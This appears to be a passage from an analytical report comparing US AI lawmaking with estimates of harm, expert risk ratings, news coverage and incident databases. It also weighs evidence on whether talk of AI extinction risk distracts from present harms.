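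| Automated decisions | 92 million on low incomes | About 400,000 a year in one insurance programme | Death or destitution | At least 11 | 0.1 |
| Frontier models | 340 million | None yet; 17,000 to 130,000 expected deaths a year | Death | 2 | 0.006 |
| Job loss among the young | 2.5 million | 0 to 300,000 or more | Years of lower pay | 1 | 0.4 |

Sexual deepfakes have over 2,000 times as many laws per million people exposed as frontier models do. This gap mostly reflects differences in how many people each law protects, and the ratio is meaningful only when those numbers are similar. A state's criminal law applies only to conduct connected with that state, so deepfake victims need a law in each of the fifty states. California's law on frontier models reaches well beyond California, so a second state that copies it adds little.

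Automated decisions affect about twenty times as many people as deepfakes but have about a sixth as many laws. This mismatch is harder to dismiss because both issues need rules in every state.

### Whether the two orders match

Ranking the issues gets around some of these difficulties, because it doesn't matter whether deepfakes have 67 laws or 90 as long as they come first. *Spearman's rank correlation* measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For n issues,

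correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ [n × (n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between an issue's two ranks. With six issues this simplifies to 1 − (sum of d²) ÷ 35.

| Issue | Rank by laws | Rank by people exposed | Rank by people seriously harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Data-centre costs | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Companion chatbots | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Automated decisions | 4 | 2 | 2 |
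| Frontier models | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Job loss among the young | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The last column is based partly on judgement. It counts everyone depicted in a deepfake as seriously harmed, uses a figure of 300,000 for lost jobs, and ranks frontier models by expected deaths. It also depends on the assumption that chatbots have seriously harmed more people than electricity bills have, which may be wrong.

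For people exposed, the squared differences in rank are 16, 1, 1, 4, 16 and 0. They add up to 38, so the correlation is 1 − 38 ÷ 35, or −0.09. For people seriously harmed, they add up to 34 and the correlation is 0.03. On these estimates, the number of laws on an issue has almost no correlation with the number of people exposed or the number seriously harmed.

Six issues are far too few to show reliably whether the number of laws passed on an issue follows the number of people it affects. Six issues can be ranked in 720 orders, and each would be equally likely if the two were unrelated. Only 12 of those orders produce a correlation of 0.886 or higher, and another 12 produce −0.886 or lower, so a result at least that extreme would occur by chance 3.3% of the time. For the next possible value, 0.829, the figure is 5.8%, so the correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual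 5% level. A real but moderate relationship would nearly always fall short of that.

### How far one estimate can move the result

The bigger problem is that several other sets of estimates are about as defensible as the one above but lead to very different answers. Each row below changes only one thing.

| Change | Correlation with people exposed | Correlation with people seriously harmed |
|---|---|---|
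| None | −0.09 | 0.03 |
| Everyone whose picture is online counts as exposed to deepfakes | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Only 10 of the 65 data-centre laws count, as laws that protect customers from higher bills | −0.09 | 0.31 |
| Chatbots have seriously harmed 180,000 people | −0.09 | 0.14 |
| AI has cost young workers no jobs | −0.09 | 0.49 |
| Only one deepfake victim in twenty suffers serious harm | −0.09 | −0.43 |

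The first change is to the definition of who is affected. The estimate for automated decisions counts everyone on Medicaid because they are all subject to its software. In much the same way, anyone with a photograph online could be the next victim of a deepfake. Counting only people already depicted in deepfakes makes the problem look small next to automated decisions.

The figure of 10 for data-centre laws is a guess. Brennen describes "a handful" of laws that put data centres in a separate price class and says several states went further to protect other customers. Alabama, for example, now has its utility regulator review contracts with very large electricity users. Most of the 65 laws serve other purposes.

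The last change would weaken the result most, and it is quite plausible. If one in twenty of the 4.7 million people suffered serious harm, that would be 235,000, fewer than the estimates for wrongful refusals and lost jobs. Deepfakes would drop to third place, and states would appear to pass fewer laws on the issues that seriously harmed more people.

Changing several assumptions at once can produce very different correlations. If only the ten customer-protection laws on data centres count, chatbots have seriously harmed 180,000 people, and no young people have lost jobs to AI, the correlation between laws and people seriously harmed is 0.89, which is just significant. The correlation with people exposed reaches 1 if the count includes everyone whose picture is online and all 120 million American users of ChatGPT, only the ten data-centre laws count, and frontier models are left out on the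 grounds that no catastrophe has happened. The remaining five issues then fall in the same order by laws and by people exposed. Each of these choices can be defended, but publishing only this result would mislead readers.

Changing which laws count in each category makes less difference. MultiState lists five laws from 2025 that are closely related to companion chatbots. For example, Maine's makes businesses tell customers when a chatbot could pass for a person, Utah's restricts what mental health chatbots may do with users' information, and Illinois and Nevada limit the use of AI in therapy. Including all five would raise the chatbot count from 16 to 21 without changing its rank.

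Laws on automated decisions are harder to count. Orrick lists three more from 2026, in Alabama, Oklahoma and Utah. The Utah law is called the Programmable Money Amendments, and the other two are general privacy acts with a section on automated decisions. Adding these three and Colorado's replacement law raises the count from 11 to 15. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* finds that 12 states regulated companion chatbots in 2026, while Brennen counted 14. If both adjustments are right, automated decisions overtake chatbots in number of laws, and the correlation between laws passed and people affected becomes 0.03 for people exposed and 0.20 for people seriously harmed.

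Narrowing the deepfake category wouldn't change much either. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* notes that four states' laws concern digital replicas, which are authorised AI copies of a person for commercial use. Removing those four would put deepfakes just behind data centres and move the correlation with people exposed from −0.09 to 0.03. Adding Connecticut's whistleblower protections for employees of frontier AI companies would raise the frontier count to three without changing its rank.

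Some important rules don't appear in any of these counts because they aren't laws. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, notes that California's privacy agency greatly extended the state's privacy law in October 2025 through regulations on automated decisions about jobs, housing, insurance and health care. The regulations apply in a state of about 39 million people.

Two observations hold in all of these versions. Job loss has the fewest laws however they are counted, whether young people have lost 300,000 jobs to AI or none. Automated decisions have fewer laws than deepfakes, even though they reach far more people than deepfakes have so far depicted. Neither observation depends on a correlation, and both fit poorly with the idea that legislators simply deal with whatever affects the most people.

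### Data that would settle the question

Adding more issues would improve this comparison most. With 20 issues instead of six, a correlation of about 0.45 would be statistically significant, so the comparison would have a fair chance of detecting a moderate relationship. The trackers already sort bills into dozens of subjects. A researcher would need to estimate how many people each subject affects before looking at the number of laws, because anyone who already knew that number would find it hard not to be influenced by it when choosing between estimates such as 4.7 million and 235,000.

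Estimates of harm need different sources for different issues. For deepfakes, a government survey could repeat the 2023 question every year, ask specifically about AI, and ask whether the victim had missed school or work or sought treatment. For insurance, regulators could require companies to report how many patients they refused, whether software recommended each refusal, and how many refusals a doctor later reversed. Hiring needs an experiment, because applicants can't report rejections by software that they don't know about. Researchers could send matched fictitious applications through the same software and count how often it rejects qualified applicants.

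The number of people affected is hardest to estimate for chatbots, because it depends on what would have happened to the same people without them. Even an accurate count of users in crisis would not show this. Comparing similar people who did and did not use companion chatbots might, if companies gave researchers access to their records.

Comparing states may be the quickest way to test whether laws follow the number of people affected. All fifty legislatures face the same six issues, but to different degrees, especially on electricity, because data centres cluster in a few regions. If the states where data centres have raised electricity bills most pass protections first, that would be much better evidence that the number of people affected matters than any ranking of the six issues. Researchers would have to allow for states copying one another's laws, which leaves fewer than fifty independent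 cases. They would also have to measure the rise in electricity bills before the laws passed, because effective laws would reduce it.

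## Government attention compared with expert ratings, news and incident records

Where nobody has good figures on harm, researchers can ask experts which risks are worst and check whether governments concentrate on those. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares 684 US federal documents about AI with the ratings of 272 experts. The largest gap was in finance. The experts considered banks and insurers extremely vulnerable to most AI risks, but only 93 of the documents mention the industry.

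### How the study measured federal attention

The documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, bills, regulations, executive orders and agency guidance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, maintains it. Hung and colleagues selected the federal documents whose last major activity, such as proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026.

They used existing classifications rather than reading the documents themselves. The MIT AI Risk Initiative had already used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify the whole archive for its AI Governance Map. The model scored each document from 1 to 3 on each of 24 risks and 14 sectors of the economy. A 1 means no mention, a 2 means a few sentences at most, and a 3 means that the document sets out specific measures in some detail. The researchers chose this model after comparing five models with six human reviewers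 on six documents, according to CSET. That is a small test for an archive of about a thousand documents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative says the patterns are only indicative while it continues to check them.

*Breadth* is the share of the 684 documents that mention a risk or sector. *Depth* is the share of those mentions that score a 3. Finance has a breadth of 13.6% and a depth of 38.7%, while national security has 60.7% and 68.0%. The most frequently mentioned risk is weaknesses in the security of AI systems, which appears in 332 documents. Only nine documents mention the risks of AI systems interacting with one another, and none mentions the welfare of AI systems.

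Hung and colleagues then compared each sector's coverage with its expert rating, one risk at a time:

normalised rating = (rating − 1) ÷ 4

sector share = documents that mention both the risk and the sector ÷ documents that mention the risk

divergence = normalised rating − sector share

For example, the median expert rated finance 5, "extremely vulnerable", for the risk of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which rescales to (5 − 1) ÷ 4 = 1. Of the 160 documents that mention this risk, 20% also mention finance, so the divergence is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80.

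Hung and colleagues score each sector by squaring its 24 divergences, averaging the squares and taking the square root. A few large divergences therefore count for more than many moderate ones. Two divergences of 0.5 give a score of 0.5, but 0.9 and 0.1, which have the same average, give 0.64. Finance scored highest. The median expert rated it 5 on 17 of the 24 risks, and it appears in less than 30% of the documents on each of the seven broad risk groups.

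A second version of the score replaces the sector share with a measure that includes depth:

coverage = √(sector share × (0.1 + 0.9 × depth))

If the documents on finance and fraud are as detailed as documents on finance in general, coverage is √(0.20 × 0.448), or 0.30, and the divergence falls from 0.80 to 0.70. Including depth can thus make a rarely mentioned sector look better covered. Finance and health care still have the largest gaps when depth is included.

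### What the finance gap can and cannot show

The size of these gaps means little because, as Hung and colleagues explain, the way the score is calculated makes it positive for most pairs. A sector that experts rate 5 would have a gap of zero only if it appeared in every document on the risk. A sector rated 3 that never appeared would have a gap of 0.5, which is smaller than the gap for finance and fraud. Hung and colleagues ask readers to treat the scores as a ranking of sectors, not as a measure of how much regulation is missing.

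Experts placed information, national security and finance among the most vulnerable sectors. By number of documents, national security ranks first of the 14 sectors and information fourth, but finance ranks tenth, behind agriculture and manufacturing. So finance's low position does not depend on the scale. But the 20% figure for fraud is less striking than it sounds, because finance's share of all the documents is lower still, at 13.6%.

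The 20% figure may also belong to a different risk. An appendix to the study swaps the definitions of two risks, fraud and "cyberattacks and weapons". If the data contains the same error, the figure describes documents on cyberattacks and weapons. The overall result for finance would hardly change, because it combines 24 risks.

AGORA's contents are a bigger worry. The archive includes proposals as well as enacted laws, so a bill that died in committee counts as much as a statute or a major executive order. It also lists some individual sections of laws as separate documents, such as one section of an act on flood forecasting. If it treats defence authorisation acts the same way, their many AI sections would inflate the count for national security. The documents also go back to 2020, while the experts were looking ahead from late 2025. Some of the enacted texts took more than a year to pass,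 one of them 664 days, so delay may explain part of any gap.

Most important, AGORA typically leaves out general laws that apply to AI without being about it. Finance and health care have many such laws. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for instance, forbids discrimination in lending whether a loan officer or a program makes the decision, and states do most insurance regulation. Hung and colleagues accept that such laws may already cover some AI risks, but add that AI may create problems that general rules handle badly, such as decisions nobody can explain. Their results can't show whether bank customers lack protection, because that would require reviewing the general laws too.

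### The survey behind the ratings

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) collected the ratings with the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

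For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this once assuming nobody adopted new safeguards and once assuming governments and companies adopted practical, cost-effective ones. Without new safeguards, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With new safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

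Hung and colleagues used only the ratings of sectors. Setting the estimates of catastrophe beside their document counts allows a comparison by risk:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | With practical safeguards | Federal documents that mention it | Of those, in detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 123 | 40 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 112 | 48 |
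| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 21 | 1 |
| Competitive race to build AI | 16.6% | 7% | 251 | 41 |
| False information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% | 91 | 25 |
| Environmental harm | Over 10% | 12% | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and unemployment | Over 10% | 11% | 36 | 7 |

The number of documents that mention a risk has little relation to the experts' estimates of that risk. The experts give concentration of power and the race to build AI similar chances of causing a catastrophe, but about twelve times as many documents mention the race. Federal officials often cite competition with China as a reason to move faster, so some of those 251 documents may not treat the race as a danger. The model should have excluded such documents under the coding rules, but it may not have done so.

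### Problems with the expert estimates

The definition of catastrophe covers both a million deaths and a $100 billion loss, which are very different in size. If a life is worth $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use, a $100 billion loss is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the threshold for deaths. Saeri and colleagues had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some risks already cost more than that every year. A harm that cost a little over $20 billion a year would still pass the new threshold by 2030 if experts added up the annual losses. An expert who gave a risk a 12% chance of catastrophe may therefore have had a financial loss in mind rather than a million deaths.

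The panel may also worry more than other experts do. The researchers could track 826 invitations, and 163 of those invitees completed the survey. Other panel members nominated themselves. Members rated the risks they specialised in, which they may have chosen to study because they found them alarming. Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts tend to give higher odds of extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records do, as happened in the 2022 tournament on extinction.

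If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one by 2030 would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks overlap. For example, a bioweapon designed with AI would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The overlap also means that adding these percentages would not give the total danger from AI.

When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results, Vasco Grilo raised another problem by asking how different the answers would be if the survey had covered all causes of harm instead of AI alone. An expert asked about AI and the collapse of democracy might estimate how likely democracy is to collapse from any cause. The survey did not measure how much AI adds to that chance, which a government needs to know when deciding what to do about AI.

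These objections weaken the percentages more than the order of the risks, but the order is also uncertain. Given the margins of error, the figure for dangerous capabilities could be anywhere from 16.9% to 26.4%, and the figure for concentration of power from 12.1% to 24.8%, so either risk could rank higher. The order also changes with the question. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked 20th in severity but eighth when the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most.

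The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the survey, which also complicates the rating for finance. Saeri and colleagues say the bank reviewed the design but had no influence on the data or their analysis. The panel included people from financial services, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. These panelists are unlikely to have changed the result by themselves, because only 13% of the experts who named an employer worked for companies other than leading AI developers, and a small group has little effect on a median.

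The meaning of "vulnerable" matters more, because the survey defined finance as the organisations that handle money, not the people whose money it is. One expert complained about a similar problem in the questions on discrimination, arguing that a person denied a loan by a bank's biased software is more vulnerable than the bank. An expert could rate finance a 5 whether a scam took $5 million from one bank or $1,000 from each of 5,000 customers. The sector ratings therefore can't show whether federal attention follows the number of people harmed.

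### Which risks the news covers

If news coverage followed harm, it would be a cheap substitute for expert surveys. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used an AI model to find negative effects of AI described in articles from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They found 12,385 articles that described at least one, and sorted the effects into the federal study's seven risk groups. They could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles on their list, mostly because of paywalls and dead links.

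In the United States, 37% of the articles covered social, economic and environmental harms, and 31% covered malicious use, such as scams and cyberattacks. Discrimination, system safety and misinformation each appeared in about 20%. Privacy and security ranked second to last in coverage in all six countries. Yet AI security is the risk that federal documents mention most, and 184 of them mention privacy. Officials who write about AI evidently have reasons besides news coverage to care about security, probably including decades of attacks on government computers.

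Harm from how people use and depend on AI, which includes emotional attachment to chatbots, received the least coverage of any group, at about 9% of articles. The data end in October 2024, the month Megan Garcia sued Character.AI. Article counts up to then would not have led anyone to expect sixteen chatbot laws by July 2026.

The published figures don't show whether the government ignores job loss while newspapers cover it, because Allaham and colleagues did not publish separate figures for the 24 risks. The social and economic group, which includes job loss, also includes the race to build AI and the failure of governments to keep up, two of the four risks that federal documents mention most.

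Differences between American outlets are better evidence that coverage does not simply follow harm. Malicious use appeared in 43% of articles from right-wing outlets. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 26% of those articles, compared with 40% of articles from outlets just right of centre. All the outlets had the same harm from AI in the United States to report, so most of that difference must come from what editors and reporters chose to cover. Even when they covered the same topic, system safety, right-wing outlets wrote about AI wiping out humanity, while left-wing outlets wrote about chatbots whose safeguards were easy to break.

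Researchers seem to emphasise different risks from journalists, although the evidence is thin. Allaham and colleagues say that misinformation and AI safety are prominent in research but are not the most covered risks in the news. They base this on examples of research rather than a count of papers. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a larger study by the same three researchers, examined news from 27 countries. Of six groups of risks, societal risks got the most coverage, existential risks came fifth and environmental risks came last. The study also found risks in the news that expert frameworks and safety tests do not cover prominently. Both studies took their articles from the same news index over the same months, so their findings are not independent.

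A fair comparison would sort research papers and news stories by the same 24 risks. It still wouldn't show whether researchers or journalists were closer to the truth. Journalists need an event to report, preferably a recent one. Researchers can study a danger before it has hurt anyone, but they need data or funding.

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, summarises a 2026 paper by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on AI incidents in the media. Coverage of fake media, child safety, cyberattacks, fraud and disruption to jobs increased, but the prominence of each theme varied a good deal over time. Xavier concludes that media reports are an incomplete measure of harm but can give early warning of subjects that are becoming important to the public and to policymakers. A government could sensibly treat them as a reason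 to investigate a subject, but they are a poor basis for deciding how much time to give it.

### Why incident databases have the same bias

An *incident database* is a public collection of reported AI harms in which each entry records a particular event. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from one of the largest, the AI Incident Database. Volunteers and editors had taken the reports mainly from the news and trade press. One incident had 58 reports, while others had only one. A handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, and the most active were current or former editors of the database. Richards and colleagues say that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics.

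Other databases share the problem. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three of them and removed duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026. More than two-thirds came only from the OECD's monitor, which groups news reports into incidents. The organisations responsible for the AI reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

The number of incidents in a database therefore depends on two things:

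incidents recorded = harmful events × chance that someone reports each one

An invented example shows what happens when the chance of a report differs:

| Harm | Harmful events | Chance of a report | Incidents recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software wrongly refuses treatment | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Pupils make fake nudes of a classmate | 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 50 |

Refusals of treatment are ten times as common as fake nudes but have a fifth as many entries in the database. Suppose legislators read the same newspapers the database draws on, and pass five laws on fake nudes and one on refusals. A researcher who used the database to measure harm would conclude that the legislature had its priorities right, when the laws match the database only because both follow news coverage.

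The chance that a harmful event is reported can also change from month to month. During a media storm, editors look for more cases of the same kind, so the number of entries in incident records can jump while the number of harmful events stays the same. Harms that develop slowly may rarely be reported at any time.

Entries also differ enormously in how many people they involve, so the number of entries doesn't measure how many people AI has harmed. Allmendinger and colleagues count an ongoing episode as one incident. A chatbot that generated undressed images of thousands of women could therefore count once, as could a single wrongful arrest.

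Statisticians sometimes use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases both have missed. If each list has 1,000 incidents and 500 appear on both, the estimated total is 1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 500 = 2,000. The method assumes that appearing on one list makes an incident no more likely to appear on the other. This assumption fails badly for AI incident databases, because they all include the famous cases and omit those the press never reported. The estimate would be too low, and it would leave out those unreported cases.

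The news research is partly circular, because Allaham and colleagues took some of the search terms for their six-country study from articles in the AI Incident Database. Their searches would tend to find more of the kinds of harm that had already made the news.

The database is more useful for studying how people respond to harm. Richards and colleagues found that incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, led to the most demand for a response and for new laws. Many incidents in which a big technology company both built and used the system got little or no formal response. They also found tentative signs that organisations received more substantial responses than individual users. The deepfake result fits the record of state laws, though reporters may have been more likely to ask for a new law when there was no company to blame.

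Company filings also leave out many AI risks. Publicly traded American companies must tell investors about important risks. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents with company filings from before and after them. In half the cases, the company did not disclose that kind of risk before or after the incident. The filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures but for only 2% of harms to things like elections, public information and the distribution of power. System failures can cost a company money, but damage to public debate usually doesn't, so investors have little reason to ask about that damage.

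### The gaps that are hardest to explain away

Job loss is the clearest case of low government attention relative to expert concern. The experts gave inequality and declining employment an 11% chance of catastrophe even with safeguards, but only 36 federal documents mention the risk, and states had passed one narrow law on displacement. Errors by the AI model are unlikely to explain so low a number. It would need to have missed six of every seven relevant documents for the true total to match the 251 on the race to build AI. General law helps less here than in finance, since unemployment insurance supports people after they lose a job but does little to stop AI from replacing them. This compares attention with experts' worry rather than with established harm, because the evidence that many young people have already lost jobs to AI is still disputed.

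The gap is even larger for concentration of power, where one of 684 documents covers the risk in detail, but it is harder to interpret. Competition law already limits what dominant companies can do, and AGORA leaves most of it out. The coding rules also require a document to discuss the risk itself, so an investigation of a cloud computing company might not count. The omission of general laws is an even bigger problem for finance.

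The contrast between heavy federal attention to AI security and light news coverage of it is also robust. Mismatched definitions can't explain it, because the news study's category contains only privacy and security, and 332 documents are too many to attribute to a few coding mistakes. This is evidence against the idea that news coverage determines what officials write about, at least on a subject where agencies have their own experts.

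### Harm records that do not start with the news

The founders of the AI Incident Database were inspired by aviation, where specialists investigate accidents in depth and publish their findings. Airlines must report serious accidents even if no journalist covers them, and officials can calculate an accident rate because they know how many flights there were. Records of AI incidents have come close to this mainly where AI overlaps with transport. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time, regulators published their investigations, and a later study used the public record to identify 24 sources of risk. Richards and colleagues note that most incidents in the database have no such reports.

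The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. If regulators published yearly totals by type of harm, researchers would have a record that didn't depend on what news editors chose to cover. Companies would still have reasons not to report some incidents, so regulators would need to check for omissions.

Random samples are the best check, because every case has the same chance of selection, whether or not it made the news. Suppose a regulator drew 1,000 of Medicare Advantage's 4.1 million yearly refusals at random, and doctors found that 50 were wrongful and caused by software. The estimated rate would be 5%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, or roughly 150,000 to 260,000 such refusals a year. Similarly, coroners in a few counties could check every suicide over a year for conversations with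 a chatbot, instead of waiting for a family to sue.

Sampling can measure harms to particular people, but not damage to public debate or the concentration of power, because these have no list of victims to draw from. Researchers would have to track indicators such as market shares or how often people believe fabricated stories, and then decide how much of any change was due to AI.

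## Whether attention to one AI issue comes at the expense of another

Federal documents mention the race to build AI about seven times as often as they mention job loss. One possible reason for gaps like this is that time spent on one danger leaves less for another. Since 2023, people who study AI's present harms have complained that talk of human extinction draws attention away from those harms, and some people who fear extinction have made the opposite complaint. Both sides tend to treat this tradeoff as obvious, but it may depend on the kind of attention, since a voter can worry about two issues at once far more easily than a committee can hold two hearings at once.

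### The two versions of the complaint

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, replied within days: "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse." They listed harms the letter had ignored, including exploited workers, fake media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

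Others made the same complaint about governments' attention. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, said in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical dangers above existing harms "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American, that corporate research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". The House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, also said that exaggerated fears about humanity's survival must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

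The critics describe at least two ways attention to one AI issue could come at the expense of another. Legislators may run out of time, or companies may steer them towards distant dangers because rules about those dangers cost little now. Marcus (2026) offers a third in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, arguing that a decade of talk about extinction has attracted investors and made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. If he is right, the talk does harm even when legislators have plenty of time, so evidence about how they divide their attention can't test his claim.

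Some critics make the reverse complaint, that small, popular bills use up the effort needed to address catastrophic risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless people stop building it, has complained that small present-day issues derailed work on preventing extinction. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, expressed a milder worry in Transformer's article *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*. He said he was glad policymakers took child safety seriously but feared a patchwork of laws that each dealt with a different risk in a different way.

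### An experiment with 10,800 people

The best test so far concerns public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in style.

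Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines on these ratings. The last column gives the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
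|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
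| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it. It did not consistently make them less worried about present harms, and in the first study it made them think AI was more capable of causing those too. Participants in the third study rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

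In the second study, however, people who had read about extinction expected present harms to have a smaller impact, though the difference just missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The drop was not trivial, at nearly 5% of the length of its scale, compared with 7% for the main effect, the rise of 0.28. But it did not recur in the larger third study. Averaging the two results, weighted by sample size, gives a drop of about 0.1 on a ten-point scale, which would matter little even if it were real.

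These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make people forget about bias or job loss, but they are much weaker evidence about governments. Participants could give every danger a 10 without giving anything up, whereas a committee with 13 hearings has to divide them among issues. Participants also answered straight after a single reading, while the critics have years of coverage in mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, likewise concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

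Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, has said he was wrong to think that attention to some AI risks distracts from others. He thinks the evidence has gone against this effect both on individuals' opinions and on the coalitions that lobby governments. His main example for the coalitions is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which he thinks benefited both the people worried about catastrophe and the people worried about present harms.

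### An early check of laws, searches and grants

Grunewald also considered that order in the first real attempt to check the claim, in late 2023. If concern about catastrophe were crowding out everything else, the order should have neglected present harms, but it dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. In the same months, members of Congress had introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and elections. Britain's AI Safety Summit that November fits the claim better, since three of its four discussions of risk were related to catastrophe. Grunewald gave this less weight because international meetings naturally favour global dangers, much as environmental summits favour climate change over litter.

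Grunewald also found that Google searches about algorithmic bias and AI ethics were higher after the burst of publicity about extinction in spring 2023 than before it. In a model that controlled for general interest in AI, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction was associated with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Grants did not shrink either. The Ford Foundation gave the League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after giving it $570,000 over five years in 2021.

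Each strand of evidence is weak, as Grunewald admitted. The search model works only if nothing else drives interest in both subjects, which is hard to believe in a year when AI was constantly in the news. Foundations plan grants months ahead, so events in May may have had little effect on a grant awarded in August. The larger problem is that every kind of interest in AI grew rapidly after ChatGPT appeared, so a subject could lose share and still get more attention. Even if attention to bias rose, it might have risen more without the talk of extinction.

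*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the distraction claim into premises and checks each one, relying partly on Grunewald. One premise is that talk of extinction leads politicians to write laws about future AI instead of present AI. Against this, the paper points out that in 2024 Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the main bill on catastrophic risk. That is good evidence about what became law, but the vetoed bill had still taken up months of California's legislative session. The paper concludes that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, though it accepts that some trade-offs exist. Risto Uuk, one of its seven authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, whose letter started much of the argument.

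### When issues compete and when they help each other

Political communication researchers have argued about this for decades on subjects other than AI. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, proposed that the public agenda is *zero-sum*, meaning that one issue can rise only if another falls. In his model, news about an issue recruits people who were worried about something else. With two issues, A and B, it becomes

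change in concern about A = b × (news about A × concern about B) − c × (news about B × concern about A)

where b and c measure how strongly news pulls people across. Suppose 40% of people think bias is the worst problem with AI and 10% think extinction is. Each gets ten news stories in a week, and b and c are both 0.01. Concern about bias then changes by 0.01 × 10 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 × 40, a fall of three percentage points. Equal coverage hurts the more popular issue because it has more people to lose. On this model, critics of extinction talk would have reason to worry even if newspapers covered both subjects evenly.

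Zhu tested the model on the federal budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession, using 48 weeks of news and opinion from June 1990 to April 1991. News about either the deficit or the war reduced concern about the other. But it increased concern about the recession, probably because reporters often mentioned the likely damage to the economy. News about the recession had no significant effect on concern about the other two issues. Zhu counted four of the six relationships as competitive, but only two of those four were statistically significant. The opinion data are also limited, because Zhu had 16 polls and drew straight lines between them to estimate opinion in the other weeks.

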